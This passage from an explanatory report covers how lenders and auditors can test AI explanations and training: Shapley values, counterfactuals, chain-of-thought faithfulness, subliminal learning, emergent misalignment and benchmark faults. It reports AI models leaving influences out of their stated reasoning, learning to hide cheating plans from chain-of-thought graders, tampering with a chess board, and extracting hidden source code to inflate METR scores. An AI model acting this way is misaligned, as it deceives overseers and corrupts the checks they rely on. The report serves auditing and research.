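where n is the number of variables, |S| is the number in the group S, and v(S) is the expected result when only the variables in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two variables it is always ½, so debt's value is ½ × (−0.20) + ½ × (−0.40) = −0.30.

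This formula is appealing because it is the only way of dividing the difference that meets four reasonable conditions. The values must add up to the whole difference. A variable that never changes the result must get zero, and two variables that always have the same effect must get the same value. If a lender adds the outputs of two models, each variable's value for the total must be the sum of its values for the two models.

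However, a Shapley value does not show what would happen if the applicant fixed the problem. Debt and a short history lower the result by 0.20 and 0.10 separately, but by 0.50 together. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and the formula assigns half to each factor. A reader who sees −0.30 next to "debt" cannot tell that debt matters much more for someone with a short history.

The calculation also grows quickly, because the number of groups doubles with each added variable. Two variables form four groups, counting the empty one. For the auto lenders' models with a thousand variables, the number of groups has more than 300 digits. SHAP, the best-known software for this, therefore usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model. With sampling, two runs on the same applicant can differ slightly, which matters when the fourth and fifth reasons are nearly equal.

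### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have changed the decision. The CFA Institute gives the example "If income were $5,000 higher, the loan would be approved". To find one, software searches for the smallest change that reaches the lender's threshold:

minimise distance (x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ threshold

where x is the real application, x′ is the changed one and f is the model.

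Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the applicant above owes $30,000 and has a two-year credit history. The software finds that she would reach 0.50 if she owed $18,000 or if her history were six years long. Comparing the two changes requires a common scale for dollars and years. A common solution is to divide each change by the typical variation in that variable. If the typical variation is $10,000 for debt and five years for history, the distances are 1.2 and 0.8, so the software reports the history. She can only wait for her history to lengthen, so a useful tool would consider only variables she can change and would report the debt.

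An analyst can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. The counterfactual needs no average applicant as a baseline, and it accounts for the combination of debt and history because everything else about the applicant stays the same. It also gives her a goal, though the lender may have replaced the model by the time she has paid off $12,000.

A counterfactual can still miss the principal reason for a refusal. Suppose another applicant scores 0.49, mostly because of her debt, and would reach 0.50 if she had lived at her address for three more months. A notice that gave only this smallest change would mention her address and omit her debt, which Regulation B does not allow. A lender could therefore offer the counterfactual as advice alongside the principal reasons, but not instead of them.

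### How the methods fail

A neural network needs a value for every input, so it cannot run on a person's debt alone. To calculate the network's output when only the debt is known, the explanation software fills in the other variables with values from other applicants and averages the results. When variables are correlated, the way the software chooses these values can change the explanation.

Suppose a network gives a score of 0.40 to applicants with high debt and 0.80 to those with low debt, and half of the applicants are in each group. The network also receives each applicant's number of credit cards but ignores it. In the lender's data, everyone with high debt has many cards and everyone else has few. An applicant with high debt and many cards gets 0.40, which is 0.20 below the average.

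| How the software fills in missing values | Value for debt | Value for cards |
|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | −0.20 | 0 |
| From applicants who match on the known variable | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In the second row, knowing that she has many cards is enough to infer that her debt is high, so the method attributes half of the decision to the cards. A notice based on that row would give the cards as a reason, though they had no effect on the decision. The first row is right in this example, but its method runs the network on people with many cards and low debt, who do not appear in the lender's data. A network that did use both variables might give almost any result for them, and the explanation would then partly describe how the network treats applicants who do not exist.

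Counterfactual explanations have the same difficulty. Software can lower the figure for an applicant's total debt and leave her monthly repayments unchanged, although the two would normally fall together. The result may describe the model accurately but still mislead her about what will happen when she pays off a loan.

The choice of baseline affects Shapley values just as it affected the scorecard. A scorecard adds up the points for each variable, so if the software fills in each variable from the comparison group, the variable's Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the group's average. The shortfalls in the scorecard table are therefore Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two methods the CFPB accepts are the same calculation with different baselines. Those methods have no direct equivalent for a network, because there are no points to compare. A lender free to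 choose the baseline could choose the one that produces the least awkward reasons.

Different methods can also disagree about the same decision without either being wrong. LIME, another widely used tool, creates slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, so it describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the approval chance falls steadily from 0.80 for an applicant with no debt to 0.40 for one who owes $20,000, and stays at 0.40 for any larger debt. For an applicant who owes $40,000, LIME would show that debt has no effect, because a few thousand dollars more or less makes no difference. Shapley values would probably show debt as a major reason, because most people owe less. A counterfactual explanation would be that she would have been approved with a debt of $15,000. LIME itself would give a different result if an analyst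 let it vary the debt by $30,000.

When a model has very many variables, it is also unclear what counts as one reason. Suppose a lender's network has six separate variables for debt, such as card balances and car loans, each with a Shapley value of −0.05, and one for credit history, with −0.20. Credit history ranks as the main reason. But if the lender adds the six together under "debt", they total −0.30 and debt becomes the main reason. Someone has to decide how to group a thousand variables before the four reasons on a notice can mean much.

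### Testing the explanation tools

These disagreements make it important to test a tool before relying on it for notices. FinRegLab, a U.S. nonprofit that tests new technologies for use in finance, has studied explanation tools on credit models and wrote a report about them with other researchers, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, updated in July 2023. In 2024, it wrote to the Treasury that people in the field still wanted regulators to set standards for evaluating post-hoc tools.

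A lender can test an explanation tool on a model whose reasons it already knows, such as the scorecard. It could hide the scorecard's table from the tool, use the tool to explain 1,000 refusals, and compare the explanations with the real points. If the tool identified the main reason correctly only 700 times, the lender would have no grounds to trust it on a network. A good result would be weaker evidence, because a scorecard has none of the combined effects that make a network hard to explain. The lender could therefore repeat the test on an artificial model with such effects built in, such as a rule that high debt counts double for applicants with a short history.

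The tool and the answer key must use the same baseline, or the comparison will count legitimate differences as errors. The lender should also run the tool several times on each applicant. If the main reason changes from run to run, the explanation an applicant gets might depend on when the lender printed the notice.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A loan officer can ask a language model why it recommended refusing a loan, and it will usually answer in clear prose, which SHAP and LIME cannot do. FinRegLab told the Treasury that there are no agreed practices for explaining language models, so a model's own explanation would be very convenient if it accurately reflected how the model reached its recommendation.

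One reason to doubt the model's account is that the model writes it after recommending a refusal. It picks each token based on the text so far, including that recommendation, so it is likely to give reasons that suit a refusal whatever caused the recommendation. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described the school method of addition after using a different method. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain of thought can influence the decision, but it can still leave out other influences.

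Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving reasoning models questions that contained hints to the answer. They measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its chain of thought, and found that the models did not always do so.

Such explanations are hard to check mainly because nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary answer. The design gets around this. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt also includes a hint that points to C. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change. If the chain of thought gives only subject-matter reasons for C, it has left out this probable cause.

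A single change of answer could be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how often chance changes the answer by asking again without the hint. If the model switches to C on 5 of 100 questions without a hint and on 45 with one, the hint probably accounts for about 40 of the changes. If 20 chains of thought mention the hint as a reason, the stated reasoning includes it in about half of the cases where it mattered.

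Suppose a loan file contains a note that the branch manager finds the applicant unreliable. A model could recommend refusal because of the note but write a sensible paragraph about her debts. An officer who read only that paragraph would have no reason to suspect that the note had influenced the recommendation. Experiments that plant similar hints in a model's input can show that such omissions occur, but only for the influences researchers thought to plant. A model that mentioned every planted hint might still omit an influence nobody had tested, such as the applicant's name.

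The problem remains when an officer makes the final decision. Under the CFPB's interpretation, when a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors she actually reviewed. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score was borderline and the officer then refused. The interpretation does not deal specifically with language models, but an officer who accepts a model's recommendation without opening the file has hardly reviewed any factors herself, so an accurate notice would have to reflect what influenced the model.

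### Changing the stated cause

The hint experiments suggest a test for any explanation. A lender that claims debt caused a refusal can change the debt figure, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the result hardly changes, debt was probably not the reason.

For the applicant with a score of 0.20, the lender could replace her debt of $30,000 with a typical debt, such as $12,000. It should then do the same for variables that the notice does not mention. If a typical debt raises her score to 0.60 and no unmentioned variable raises it by more than 0.03, the explanation has passed a fairly demanding test. If a typical postcode raises it to 0.55, the notice has left out a principal reason. The lender should check the score as well as the decision, because replacing a variable can raise the score substantially without bringing it to the approval threshold.

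This test can mislead when a refusal has two sufficient causes. An applicant might have both a recent bankruptcy and no income, either of which would keep her score near zero. Changing only one would have no effect, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. Changing both at once would show that they did. Correlated variables also need care, since a lender that lowers an applicant's debt in the test should usually lower her repayments too.

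Explaining a language model's decision requires repeated runs, because its answer can vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan application in 80 of 100 runs and nearly always cites the applicant's debt. The lender edits the file so that she owes $3,000 instead of $30,000, and the model still recommends refusal in 78 of 100 runs, now citing her short time in her job. The debt evidently made little difference to the recommendation. If the lender then restores the debt, changes only her name, and sees refusals fall to 45, it has found that her name influences the recommendation, even though it appeared in none of the written reasons.

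None of this requires white-box access, so a bank can test a vendor's model as it would its own, provided the contract allows enough queries. It can test a sample of refusals each month and keep the results for its examiners. The test is much better at exposing a false reason than at proving that a list of reasons is complete. If the model uses only three variables, the bank can change everything that the notice leaves out, but with a thousand it can change each one separately and not every combination. If the model reads a letter from the applicant, any word in it might have changed the decision.

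## Checking how a model was trained

If a lender finds that an applicant's name influences a model's recommendation, it still doesn't know where the fault came from. The model may have learned it from old loan files or from the way its developer scored its answers. Someone who checks training therefore has to establish what data the developer used and whether it had the right to use them, what behaviour the developer rewarded, how training changed the model, and whether the developer intended that change.

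| What to establish | What must be open to inspection | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rights | The data, or detailed records of its sources, licences and filtering | The developer, and suppliers for their own parts |
| Rewarded behaviour | Instructions to human raters, the automated graders, samples of scored answers | The developer |
| Change in the model | Weights from before and after training | The developer, or anyone if it publishes both |
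| Intended or not | A statement of the aim written before training, and results from before and after | Whoever ordered the training |

A bank that pays to query a vendor's model usually has none of this. If it instead downloads published weights and trains the model further on its own records, it can answer all four questions about that stage of training, but it depends on the developer for answers about earlier stages.

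### Where the data came from

Financial firms wanted AI vendors to provide a "nutrition label" showing what data trained a model and where that data came from, Monitor Daily reported. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body, published a paper on such labels in March 2026. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026), one of the council's working groups wrote it with the bank PNC. The paper recommends a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used for AI. Staff can use an accompanying video to make the case for labels inside their own firms.

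A label for a set of past loans might contain the following made-up entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The bank's own loan records |
| Period | 2015 to 2021 |
| Size | 180,000 approved loans |
| Gaps | No refused applicants; income missing in 12% of records |
| Rights | Customers supplied the data for their loans; the legal department cleared it for training in 2022 |
| Changes | The bank removed duplicates and zip codes |

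A validator could spot several familiar weaknesses from this label without examining the model itself. The data come mostly from years of low interest rates, leave out refused applicants and may still contain variables that stand in for the zip codes.

The person who fills in a label can only record what they know about the data. The bank knows how it collected its own loan records, but the developer of a language model may have collected text from billions of web pages, and nobody can list the gaps in such a collection with the same confidence.

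The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They fill in a template with the kinds of sources they used, such as public datasets, licensed data and scraped websites. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* finds significant shortcomings in the template, but still describes the summary as the best chance for now to glimpse what goes into the leading models. A bank could learn from a summary that a model was trained on scraped websites, but probably not whether those websites included a page with an outdated rule on late fees.

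California's own disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* suggests that developers might comply with such laws as vaguely as they can because a vague disclosure is easier to defend in court than a specific one. Artists, writers and publishers have sued AI companies over the use of their work, so a developer that is unsure of its rights to some of its data has a reason to say little about any of it.

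Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators, and its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored some of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The two averages therefore do not show how much any one company's disclosure changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025) reports large differences between companies, so a bank that cares about training data can still benefit from comparing vendors.

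### What open data makes possible

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models as well as their weights. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's answer to documents in that data. Users can see which stretches of an answer also occur in the training documents, and can open those documents.

Suppose a model tells a bank employee that "the fee is waived if the customer pays within ten days", and a tool of this kind finds the same words in an old page from another bank's website. The employee has good reason to distrust the answer. A developer could use the match to find similar pages and remove them before the next round of training. Open data also lets a tester check whether test questions were in the training data.

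A match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may occur in hundreds of documents, and the model might have produced it without any of them. Finding no match proves even less, because a model can learn a rule from a thousand pages and state it in words that occur in none of them. Matching text is therefore most useful for quotations, names, numbers and stock phrases. It would not explain why a model recommends refusing one applicant and not another, since neither applicant's file was in the training data.

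### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even someone who read every training document might miss what a model will learn from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They gave a model, the "teacher", an instruction such as "You love cats" and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies without showing it the instruction. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each.

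The student often names the teacher's animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 replies from a teacher with the cat instruction named the cat 87% of the time. An inspector who read all the training data would have found only numbers.

The usual explanation relies on the student starting as a copy of the teacher. The instruction about cats slightly changes the teacher's activations, and so the numbers it produces. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student produces similar numbers. Because the student started with the teacher's weights, the easiest adjustment may have much the same effect as the instruction, including on questions about animals. The same numbers would lead to a different adjustment in a model that started with different weights.

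This fits the results of Cloud and colleagues. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model but not between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models, and traced this to parts of the trait's internal direction that are specific to each model.

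The condition is less strict than it first appeared. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models from the Pythia family, which come in versions that differ in starting weights and in the order of the training data. The paper counted how many students came to prefer the animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
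|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is typically close to zero when the models share neither, but the largest rise in that group was 61 points. A developer can greatly reduce the risk, but not remove it, by generating data with an unrelated model.

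The method of training matters too. Developers often adapt a large model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B and A are two narrow grids of numbers, r is their width, or rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition has only 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of the method. Feng and colleagues dispute this. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. The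 87% figure comes from a rank-1 addition. When all the weights were trained on the same data, the student named the cat only 3% of the time.

Feng and colleagues expected that restricting how much a model can change would protect it, but this made transfer stronger. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened transfer, as did more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple solutions. A student with little freedom might do best by making one general change that accounts for many lists at once, while a student with a lot of freedom can fit the lists without affecting its choice of animal. Full training is not a reliable safeguard either, since Tang and colleagues still observed transfer when they used it on a Pythia model.

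An ordinary test can easily miss a trait acquired in this way. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with a standard opening instruction telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same instruction, about 98% of its answers mentioned wolves. With no opening instruction, 13% did, not far above the original model's 9%. With an instruction that called it Qwen, fewer than 1% did.

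Dubiński and colleagues used numbers to pass on more worrying traits than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student had seen neither names nor French in this training, but it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Another teacher cheated in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each step, which carry more information than the numbers alone. For a bank, the French experiment is more disturbing, because a model that responds differently to female names is close to what fair-lending law is meant to prevent.

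Cleaning the data may not help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

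A trait can even pass through data that no teacher wrote. Many developers train models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Feng and colleagues describe a method that scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" shifts a model towards the better answer:

score = ln (P(better) ÷ P(worse)) with the instruction − ln (P(better) ÷ P(worse)) without it

If the better answer is twice as likely as the worse one without the instruction and four times as likely with it, the score is ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a student model on only the highest-scoring pairs can give it the preference. Every pair comes from an existing dataset, and only the choice of pairs passes on the trait.

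A check on training data has to cover how the developer made and selected it. If models generated some of the data, the record should include which models, what instructions they had, and whether they share a base model with the one being trained. For selected data, the record should include the selection rule and what the developer left out. A nutrition label for the dataset could include these facts, but usually only the developer can supply them.

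### What the developer rewarded

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to shape its behaviour. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs a test, or another language model with a list of criteria.

The score used to train a model can differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose a vendor trains a bank's customer service chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers give five stars when the chatbot promises to refund a fee. The chatbot will tend to promise more refunds, including ones the bank does not owe. Nothing in the transcripts looks false or unlawful by itself. To find the cause, a checker has to know that the chatbot was trained to earn high ratings, and compare highly rated answers with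 the bank's policy.

A reasoning model's chain of thought can reveal during training that the model is earning rewards in an unintended way. For example, if a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, its score may rise because it writes better programs or because its code returns the exact values the tests expect. A developer can't tell which from the score alone. But the chain of thought may contain a plan to look up the expected values, and a developer who reads it can then correct the tests.

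In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found related evidence in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without the usual safety training. Before they rewarded the model for insecure code, its chains of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, some mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona instead. Models rewarded for incorrect advice also mentioned such alternative personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. Someone who saw only the reward scores would have thought training was going as planned.

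If the grader penalises any chain of thought that contains a plan to cheat, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. Training may well favour the second, because the model still gets the reward for cheating. The developer would then see fewer suspicious chains of thought and could wrongly conclude that the cheating had stopped. Rewarding chains of thought for looking careful or honest has the same drawback.

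OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so a chain of thought that looks good does not directly raise the model's score. Some indirect pressure may remain, because the same weights produce both the chain of thought and the answer, and training that changes the style of one can affect the other. The experiments with planted hints showed that models can also leave influences out of their reasoning for other reasons.

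The main difficulty for outsiders is confirming the practice. A checker would need the exact text each grader received at every stage of training, because even one stage that rewarded reasoning for how it looked could make later chains of thought less informative. Without those records, a chain of thought that mentions cheating is still strong grounds for concern, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence of good behaviour.

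### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer can know exactly what data and reward it used to train a model and still be surprised by the result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

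Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that other kinds of bad training data had a similar effect to insecure code. They created sets of bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. All the copies trained on bad advice gave such answers, while those trained on matching sets of good advice did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

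Subtle errors caused slightly more of this misalignment than obvious ones. That makes inspection harder, because a reviewer would quickly notice advice to never see a doctor but could miss a wrong detail in a plausible, technical answer.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues compared their activations before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that unpacks a layer's activations into features, with 2.1 million features. For each one they calculated

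change = average activation after training − average activation before training

over the same 44 prompts. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and tested each by artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o. Ten of them stood out for the misaligned answers they produced. Weakening the same features in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

The researchers then examined the texts that most activated these ten features. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests how training on bad car advice could lead to advice to rob a bank. GPT-4o had probably learned to represent many kinds of character from the text it was first trained on. Strengthening the representation of a malicious or sarcastic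 character increases the likelihood of the bad car advice that the training rewarded, along with everything else such a character might say.

The comparison also detected changes that the researchers' ordinary test had missed. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, misaligned answers first appeared in the test when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also gave no misaligned answers on the test. The feature was more active in that model too, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

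A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), supports the general picture. It reports similar comparisons for several models and finds that training shifted only 7% to 27% of their features. In misaligned models, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became stronger, while features for refusing requests, showing empathy and responding to a crisis became weaker. A reviewer would therefore have a limited number of large changes to check, though even a small percentage of millions of features is a lot.

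The toxic persona may not be the cause in every case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank adaptation on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. When they steered a model away from the persona while training all its weights, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. A check based on one known feature could therefore miss misalignment from a kind of training that its designers had not studied, and trying to suppress that feature could increase the misalignment.

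Wang and colleagues point out that their task was also fairly easy. They knew what behaviour they were looking for, could detect it with a few dozen prompts, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training on narrow data. When they ranked the features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading that list might have noticed them. A full training process changes many behaviours at once, so the warning signs could be lost among thousands of legitimate changes.

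Comparing a model before and after the last stage of training requires both sets of weights and a sparse autoencoder trained on the model. If the developer publishes only the final weights, outsiders can study what the model represents but not what that stage changed.

### Whether the change was the intended one

A list of changed features does not show which changes are faults, because that depends on the purpose of the training. Stronger sarcasm would be a success if the model was trained to write comedy, but a warning sign if it was trained on health advice. Someone has to write down the purpose beforehand, including what should stay the same, or it is too easy to explain any result as intended.

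Suppose a bank trains a model on 5,000 of its letters so that drafts follow the bank's style. Before training, the bank writes down that greetings, length and vocabulary should change, but that the model's answers about fees and its refusals to disclose customers' data should not. It asks the model 500 questions about fees and disclosure before and after training. If the number of wrong answers rises from 4 to 31, the training has changed something it was not meant to change, even if the model's drafts are excellent. The bank can then look for the cause in the training letters, some of which might quote old fees.

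A developer that repairs an unintended change also has to check whether the repair worked. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on a small amount of correct data. After 35 steps with four examples each, secure code had removed almost all the misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. But after further training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mainly suppressed the broader misalignment. A developer that tested only for misaligned answers would have concluded that both models were repaired.

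Someone who can only query a model can compare its answers before and after an update but not its features. This is a limited form of the research on "before and after states" that the Treasury called for, and it depends on the vendor giving the bank notice of the update and enough time to ask both versions the same questions. If the vendor replaces the old version without warning, the bank can make the comparison only if it has already stored the old version's answers.

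## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be read

A tester who can only query a model must judge it by its outputs. One bad output proves that the model has a fault. If a bank's chatbot quotes a late fee that the bank has abolished, the tester knows that it can quote the wrong fee, even without knowing why. A tester can also compare two versions of a model on the same questions and estimate how often a model fails on questions like those in the test. No number of correct answers can prove that a model never fails, but they can put an upper bound on how often it fails on such questions.

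### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a bank asks its chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no wrong answers. If each answer has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early trials of medical treatments, gives the exact formula. The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 questions, it gives a limit of 0.1%, which allows about 1,000 wrong answers a day if the model answers a million questions a day. To lower the limit to one wrong answer a day, the bank would have to ask 3 million questions without a failure.

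Medical researchers use the rule when a side effect does not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no adverse events does not prove a treatment harmless, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The same questions apply to testing a chatbot. If the employee who checks its answers notices only half of the wrong ones, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

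The limit is also higher for any smaller group of questions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups such as patients of a particular age. If only 150 of the bank's 3,000 questions were in Spanish, up to 2% of its Spanish answers could be wrong.

Repetition makes a test look larger than it is. If the 3,000 questions are 100 questions, each worded in 30 similar ways, a chatbot that answers one wording correctly will probably do the same for most of the others. The test then provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the limit is closer to 3%.

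### Whether use resembles the test

The rule of three assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the questions the model will get in use. With a readable model, a tester can often check this. The credit scorecard with three age bands, three income bands and two kinds of home has only 18 combinations. A tester can try all of them, and every future applicant will match one. The table also shows that nothing else about an applicant can affect her score.

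Nobody has a list of the input differences that affect a language model's answers. A bank's staff will probably write short, clear test questions, while customers paste in whole emails, mix languages or return to a subject after twenty messages. The tester cannot tell from the weights which of these differences, if any, affect the answers. Even a detail that seems irrelevant can matter. For example, the opening instruction determined how often Nief and colleagues' student model mentioned wolves.

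The bank can improve the match by drawing its test questions from real conversations. But it has none before the launch, and customers will ask about different things when interest rates change or the bank introduces a new product. Even a test with realistic questions can fail to measure what the tester thinks it measures.

### Leaked and faulty questions

AI companies have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the code from before the problem was solved, and has to change the code to solve it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and leaves everything else working.

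OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, three engineers per problem, and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

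| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for something the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. A correct solution that used any other name would have failed.

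The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near that ceiling, a higher score could easily mean that a model was better at guessing what the tests checked for. The true ceiling may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems.

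The 12 projects are public, so their code and release notes can end up in training data, and a model that has already seen the solution does not have to guess. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

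OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task. The audit therefore found leaks affecting models from three companies, but it does not show how many points the leaks added to any model's score. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

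A tester can easily correct for the effect if she knows which questions leaked. Suppose a model has seen 100 of 500 questions, gets all of those right and gets 70% of the others right. Its score is 76%, but a tester who drops the leaked questions will report 70%. With access to the training data, she could search for the leaked questions. Without it, she can ask the model to recite the questions, but this can only confirm a leak, not rule one out, because a model may have learned from questions it can't recite.

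A bank can prevent most leaks of test questions into training data by writing its own questions, keeping them private and getting the vendor to agree not to train on its queries. It still needs to check its answer key, because a key with last year's fees would mark correct answers wrong.

### Scores earned by cheating

A score also doesn't show whether the model did the task or found a way around it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may be much faster.

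METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
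|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

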